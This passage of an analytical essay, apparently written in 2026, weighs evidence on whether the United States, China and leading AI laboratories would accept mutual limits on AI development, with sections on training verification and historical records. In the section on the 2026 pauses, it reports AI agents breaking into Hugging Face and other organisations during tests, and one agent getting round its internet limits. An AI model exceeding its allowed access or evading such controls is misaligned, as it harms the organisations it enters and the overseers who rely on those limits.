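| China agrees to a dialogue and an incident channel | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| Xi says AI must stay under human control | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 0.43 |
| Trump rejects a slowdown and global regulation | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The United States tightens chip controls in the week of the summit | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.35 |

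Other numbers would also be reasonable, but it is hard to find any that make the Chinese statements strong evidence either way. The dialogue and the remark about human control may also both come from Xi's wish for calmer relations with Washington. If so, they should not count as separate evidence.

Trump's remarks are more informative because a president who wanted a mutual limit would have some reason not to call its supporters conspirators. But the remarks don't rule out a deal between the US and China, since CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together.

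Even if Trump turned out to be willing to accept restraint, a historian would still have to ask whether the next president would have kept his promise. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, which is a poor basis for a long agreement. The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and Trump's treasury and commerce departments were quarrelling about chip exports. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Beijing did not really know whom it could talk to.

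### Two readings of China's aims

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has collected evidence that China might accept restraint. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites China's action plan for global AI governance, the declaration on AI safety from a 2023 summit in Britain, and a safety institute founded by leading Chinese experts. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence, and that talk of such a race was itself dangerous.

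Chinese scholars have made a similar case. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) argues that China and the United States should not neglect cooperation on AI safety. Her essay opens a collection, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The collection also reports that CISS and the Brookings Institution have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and international security since 2019. The participants could one day be useful witnesses to what each side thought possible, although they would not have made the decisions themselves.

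Dominik Mierzejewski and Martyna Sulima Samujłło are more sceptical. In *Framing AI at the UN* (2026), they studied what Chinese representatives told the United Nations about AI in 2024 and 2025. They found that the representatives deliberately used "normative ambiguity", supporting broad principles that different governments can interpret as they like. If this finding is right, a long list of Chinese statements in favour of safety may contain very few commitments that anyone could hold Beijing to.

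Both readings could be correct. Chinese leaders may sincerely fear some of the dangers and still avoid any promise that would slow their companies. The head of China's Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that "certain nations and organizations", by which he meant American companies, could now use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems on a large scale, and that this put Chinese infrastructure at risk. Someone with that fear might welcome a limit on both countries, or might insist that China catch up first.

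Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is mainly about how hard China is racing, which is easier to establish than what it would have agreed to. A government that isn't trying to build superintelligence might sign a ban on it, or it might refuse because a ban would bring in foreign inspectors or restrict the commercial AI it wants.

A specific private offer would help to separate the two readings. A willing China would probably start to discuss numbers and inspections, while one that relied on ambiguity would go back to principles. Guo's vague answer in September is not evidence of the latter, because no government had made China an offer and a spokesman at a daily briefing could hardly have negotiated with a journalist.

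### An offer that keeps the lead

Amodei's essay is the closest thing to an invitation. He wrote that pacing AI development globally would require cooperation with China. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, so the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The state-run *Global Times* called this a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that Beijing would want to know what cooperation could look like while Washington restricted China's access to computing power.

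Beijing had reasons to be suspicious of Anthropic in particular. In May the company had published a paper that urged Washington to take tougher measures against Chinese AI and described one scenario in which the United States kept a lead of 12 to 24 months. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticized Anthropic's paper for not calling for dialogue instead.

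A Chinese refusal of Amodei's terms would be weak evidence of unwillingness to accept restraint, because the terms are lopsided, like the offers refused in 1970. Stalin likewise suspected that the Baruch Plan would preserve an American monopoly. If Amodei is right that China would misuse a lead, equal terms might be too dangerous to offer, but then his proposal cannot show whether China would have accepted them.

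According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster wrote that the United States must first prove that its AI companies face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. Washington could treat this as an excuse to delay the talks. It could also have offered to open both countries' laboratories to equal audits, which would have been an easy way to find out whether China was stalling.

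Observers also explain away a government's interest in talks by its position in the race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump feels free to approve talks because he is confident that America is ahead. Chinese commentators think Washington asked for them because it fears that China is gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). People who explain every offer from a rival this way will learn very little about whether it would have held back.

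Mistrust has also spread to safety measures. According to a CISS analysis, a Chinese government database classified a flaw in Anthropic's Claude as a planted "backdoor", after which the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. American officials were considering extra security reviews of Chinese models. Each measure may be sensible on its own, but together they could lead both governments to treat safety proposals as tricks.

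### What the heads of laboratories say

Rival laboratories face the same problem on a smaller scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed having outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of work between companies, and securing cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right".

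Musk's past conduct makes his agreement weak evidence. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. He may have sincerely wanted a pause and expected not to get one, but a competitor who was behind and unwilling to hold back would have signed too.

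Altman's promise is somewhat stronger evidence, because evaluators inside OpenAI could embarrass the company. However, a company can let evaluators in and keep training as fast as before, so the promise is better evidence that OpenAI would accept verification than that it would accept a limit on training.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His reply doesn't show what Meta would do under an agreement. A company trying to catch up has good reason to dislike a slowdown that keeps its rivals ahead.

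Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already answered a more useful question at Davos in January 2026. An interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too, and he said he thought so. His answer fits the definition of a willing rival very well. But the condition is so hard to meet that saying yes committed him to almost nothing. An unwilling executive could have given the same answer, confident that some company would carry on.

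Lab heads also have a legal reason to be vague. Competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, which is partly meant to stop companies from restricting supply together. A lab head willing to hold back could therefore, on a lawyer's advice, refuse a rival's offer or decline to discuss it.

### The pauses of 2026

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused again after an agent got round the limits on its internet access. It also shelved a model planned for release in October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Reuters. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured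 tests, wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Someone could easily cite this as proof that other laboratories carry on when one stops.

The models that OpenAI's competitors released in September prove very little about whether those companies would have accepted restraint. OpenAI had not asked anyone to join its pauses, and it announced the first one only after it had begun. The competitors' models were probably the result of months of earlier work, so the release dates are weak evidence of whether anyone slowed their training. OpenAI was also fixing its own safety failures, so a competitor that thought its own systems were under control would have seen no reason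 to stop, even if it would have accepted a mutual pause.

Suppose a willing competitor had a 5 per cent chance of publicly joining such a pause, and an unwilling one a 1 per cent chance. If we initially thought there was a 40 per cent chance that a competitor was willing, its not joining would lower that only to 39 per cent.

OpenAI could have learned much more by announcing that it would delay its next large training run for three months if Anthropic and Google did the same, with evaluators at all three companies to check. A refusal would then have been a reply to an actual offer, though still an ambiguous one, since lawyers or investors might have forced it.

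The pauses do show that a leading laboratory can stop some of its work for a few weeks without collapsing. This weakens the argument that competition makes any pause impossible, though stopping for a year could have very different effects.

### What OpenAI's founders believed about DeepMind

A lawsuit can make a company's internal files public much sooner than a government opens its archives. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it in 2024, and the case made public many of the founders' early emails.

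In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. In 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, reminded him that one aim of OpenAI was to avoid an AI dictatorship, and that he feared Hassabis might create one.

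The e-mails are good evidence of what these people believed, because they wrote them to each other years before the lawsuit. They show that fear of DeepMind helped start a new competitor, but not that anyone had asked DeepMind what limits it would accept. Altman went straight from the claim that nobody could stop AI to the question of who should build it first.

Hassabis, by contrast, has said that when he founded DeepMind he expected researchers to work together as they approached human-level AI, perhaps in an international centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory. DeepMind's founders also asked Google to set up an ethics board as part of the sale. If Hassabis was sincere about cooperating, OpenAI's founders may have misjudged him. But the plan was easy for him to favour, because DeepMind was then ahead and would have had great influence over any joint project. His account is also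 a later recollection that makes him look good.

OpenAI made a comparable promise in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival met that description, and its founders' view of DeepMind suggests that DeepMind would have found it hard to qualify.

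Historians can read OpenAI's discussions about DeepMind, which Musk's lawsuit exposed, but not DeepMind's discussions about whether it would have slowed down for OpenAI. Lawyers also chose which messages to put before the court, and they were looking for evidence of broken promises to Musk rather than missed chances for restraint.

### What traces does AI development leave?

Unlike a nuclear test, a training run sends out no signal that other countries can detect. It does use a lot of electricity and many thousands of specialised chips, so outsiders can estimate how much computing power a country or company has. They have much more trouble finding out what it does with that power.

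| Trace | Who has it | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and their power supply | Satellite operators, electricity companies | How much computing power exists | The same building can train a new model or serve customers |
| Chip sales | Manufacturers, customs officials | Who could train a large model | Smuggling, and access through other countries |
| Training logs and saved copies of models | Laboratories | What a laboratory trained, and when | The laboratory can delete or alter them |
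| Internal messages | Laboratories, sometimes courts | Why its leaders went ahead | Automatic deletion; people avoid writing things down |
| Instructions to negotiators | Governments | Which limits they would have accepted | Secrecy, often for decades |

Chip use is already hard to follow. The United States tightened its export rules in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres outside China, such as in Malaysia and Singapore. Software improvements are even harder to follow, because a laboratory can learn to train an equally capable model with fewer chips.

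An AI laboratory that discusses a rival's offer of restraint in automatically deleted chats may leave no record of why it refused. In a lawsuit over Google's app store, a federal judge found in 2023 that the company had failed to preserve employees' chats, many of which its system deleted after 24 hours. The case was not about AI, but Google owns the AI laboratory DeepMind.

Government records last longer but take longer to become public. Americans can start requesting a president's papers five years after he leaves office, though he can keep some closed for twelve years and classified files can stay closed longer. Chinese law generally requires archives to open after 25 years, with exceptions for national security. The Chinese Foreign Ministry once let historians read many files from before 1966, but it withdrew most of them from about 2012. Historians may therefore learn what Trump's officials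 expected of Xi long before they learn what Xi would have accepted, and many will be tempted to judge China from American documents.

### Could each side check that the other was holding back?

Yonadav Shavit proposed a system for verifying limits on training in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model. It has three parts:

1. Each advanced chip occasionally saves a snapshot of part of the model it is training.
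2. The laboratory keeps a record of the whole training run, and inspectors check that the record would really have produced the snapshots.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

The second part would also be useful to historians, because a laboratory could not easily invent a false training history later that matched the snapshots. But the system would record only what a laboratory trained, not whether the laboratory would have stopped if a rival had.

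The objections are serious. Countries already own many chips without these features, and a determined government might tamper with new ones. Laboratories would worry that inspectors could steal their models. Above all, a chip that reports to an inspector looks much like a chip with a backdoor. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over suspected security risks of this kind in a chip it sold to China. If Beijing refused American monitoring chips, it might be because it feared spying rather than because it planned to cheat. A system that both countries had designed and built would be a fairer test.

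Verification may also matter less if the follower depends on the leader. American security agencies claimed in September that Chinese developers had used a technique called distillation to extract capabilities from leading American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies used the technique. If the agencies are right and distillation explains much of China's progress, an American pause would have slowed China somewhat even without China's agreement. Soviet designers might similarly have needed longer without American hydrogen bomb tests. The United States would then lose less if China exploited its restraint, but this protection would not last long if Chinese laboratories could make the same advances alone.

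### Testing offers while there is still time

Many proposals address how to verify an AI agreement, but few address how to record whether a rival would have accepted one. Protesters have come closer to proposing such a record than most scholars have. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office and asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies agreed to stop too. Hassabis came close to saying this at Davos, but he was answering a hypothetical question, and he added the condition that every country in the world agree as well.

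Such a pledge would be much more informative if it named a few rivals, a date and a limit that evaluators could check. A company might still sign for publicity, expecting one of the others to refuse. But if all of them signed, each would have to stop or openly break its word, so signing would be riskier for a company that did not mean it.

Governments could begin with something smaller than a limit on training. Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They could go further and let each other watch one test, which would reveal a little about how willing each side is to accept inspectors. American officials might object that even this would teach China how to build better models, and Chinese officials would probably have the same worry about the United States.

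The incident channel will provide another test if either side uses it to report an embarrassing accident. Both a government willing to accept restraint and an unwilling one would want to avoid a war, so suppose the willing government would report an accident with probability 0.6 and the unwilling one with probability 0.4. A report would then raise the probability that the government was willing from 0.40 to 0.50. This is a bigger change than any of the Chinese statements in the earlier table justified, but it would not settle the question.

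Officials and executives could also write down now how they expect a rival to answer a particular offer, and seal the forecasts for ten years. Historians would then know whether a government that refused to ask expected to be turned down or did not want an agreement. But a sealed forecast could leak, or a court could demand it. If an executive wrote that a competitor would probably agree to pause, anyone who later sued the company for going ahead could use the forecast as evidence, so the company's lawyers would probably advise against writing it.
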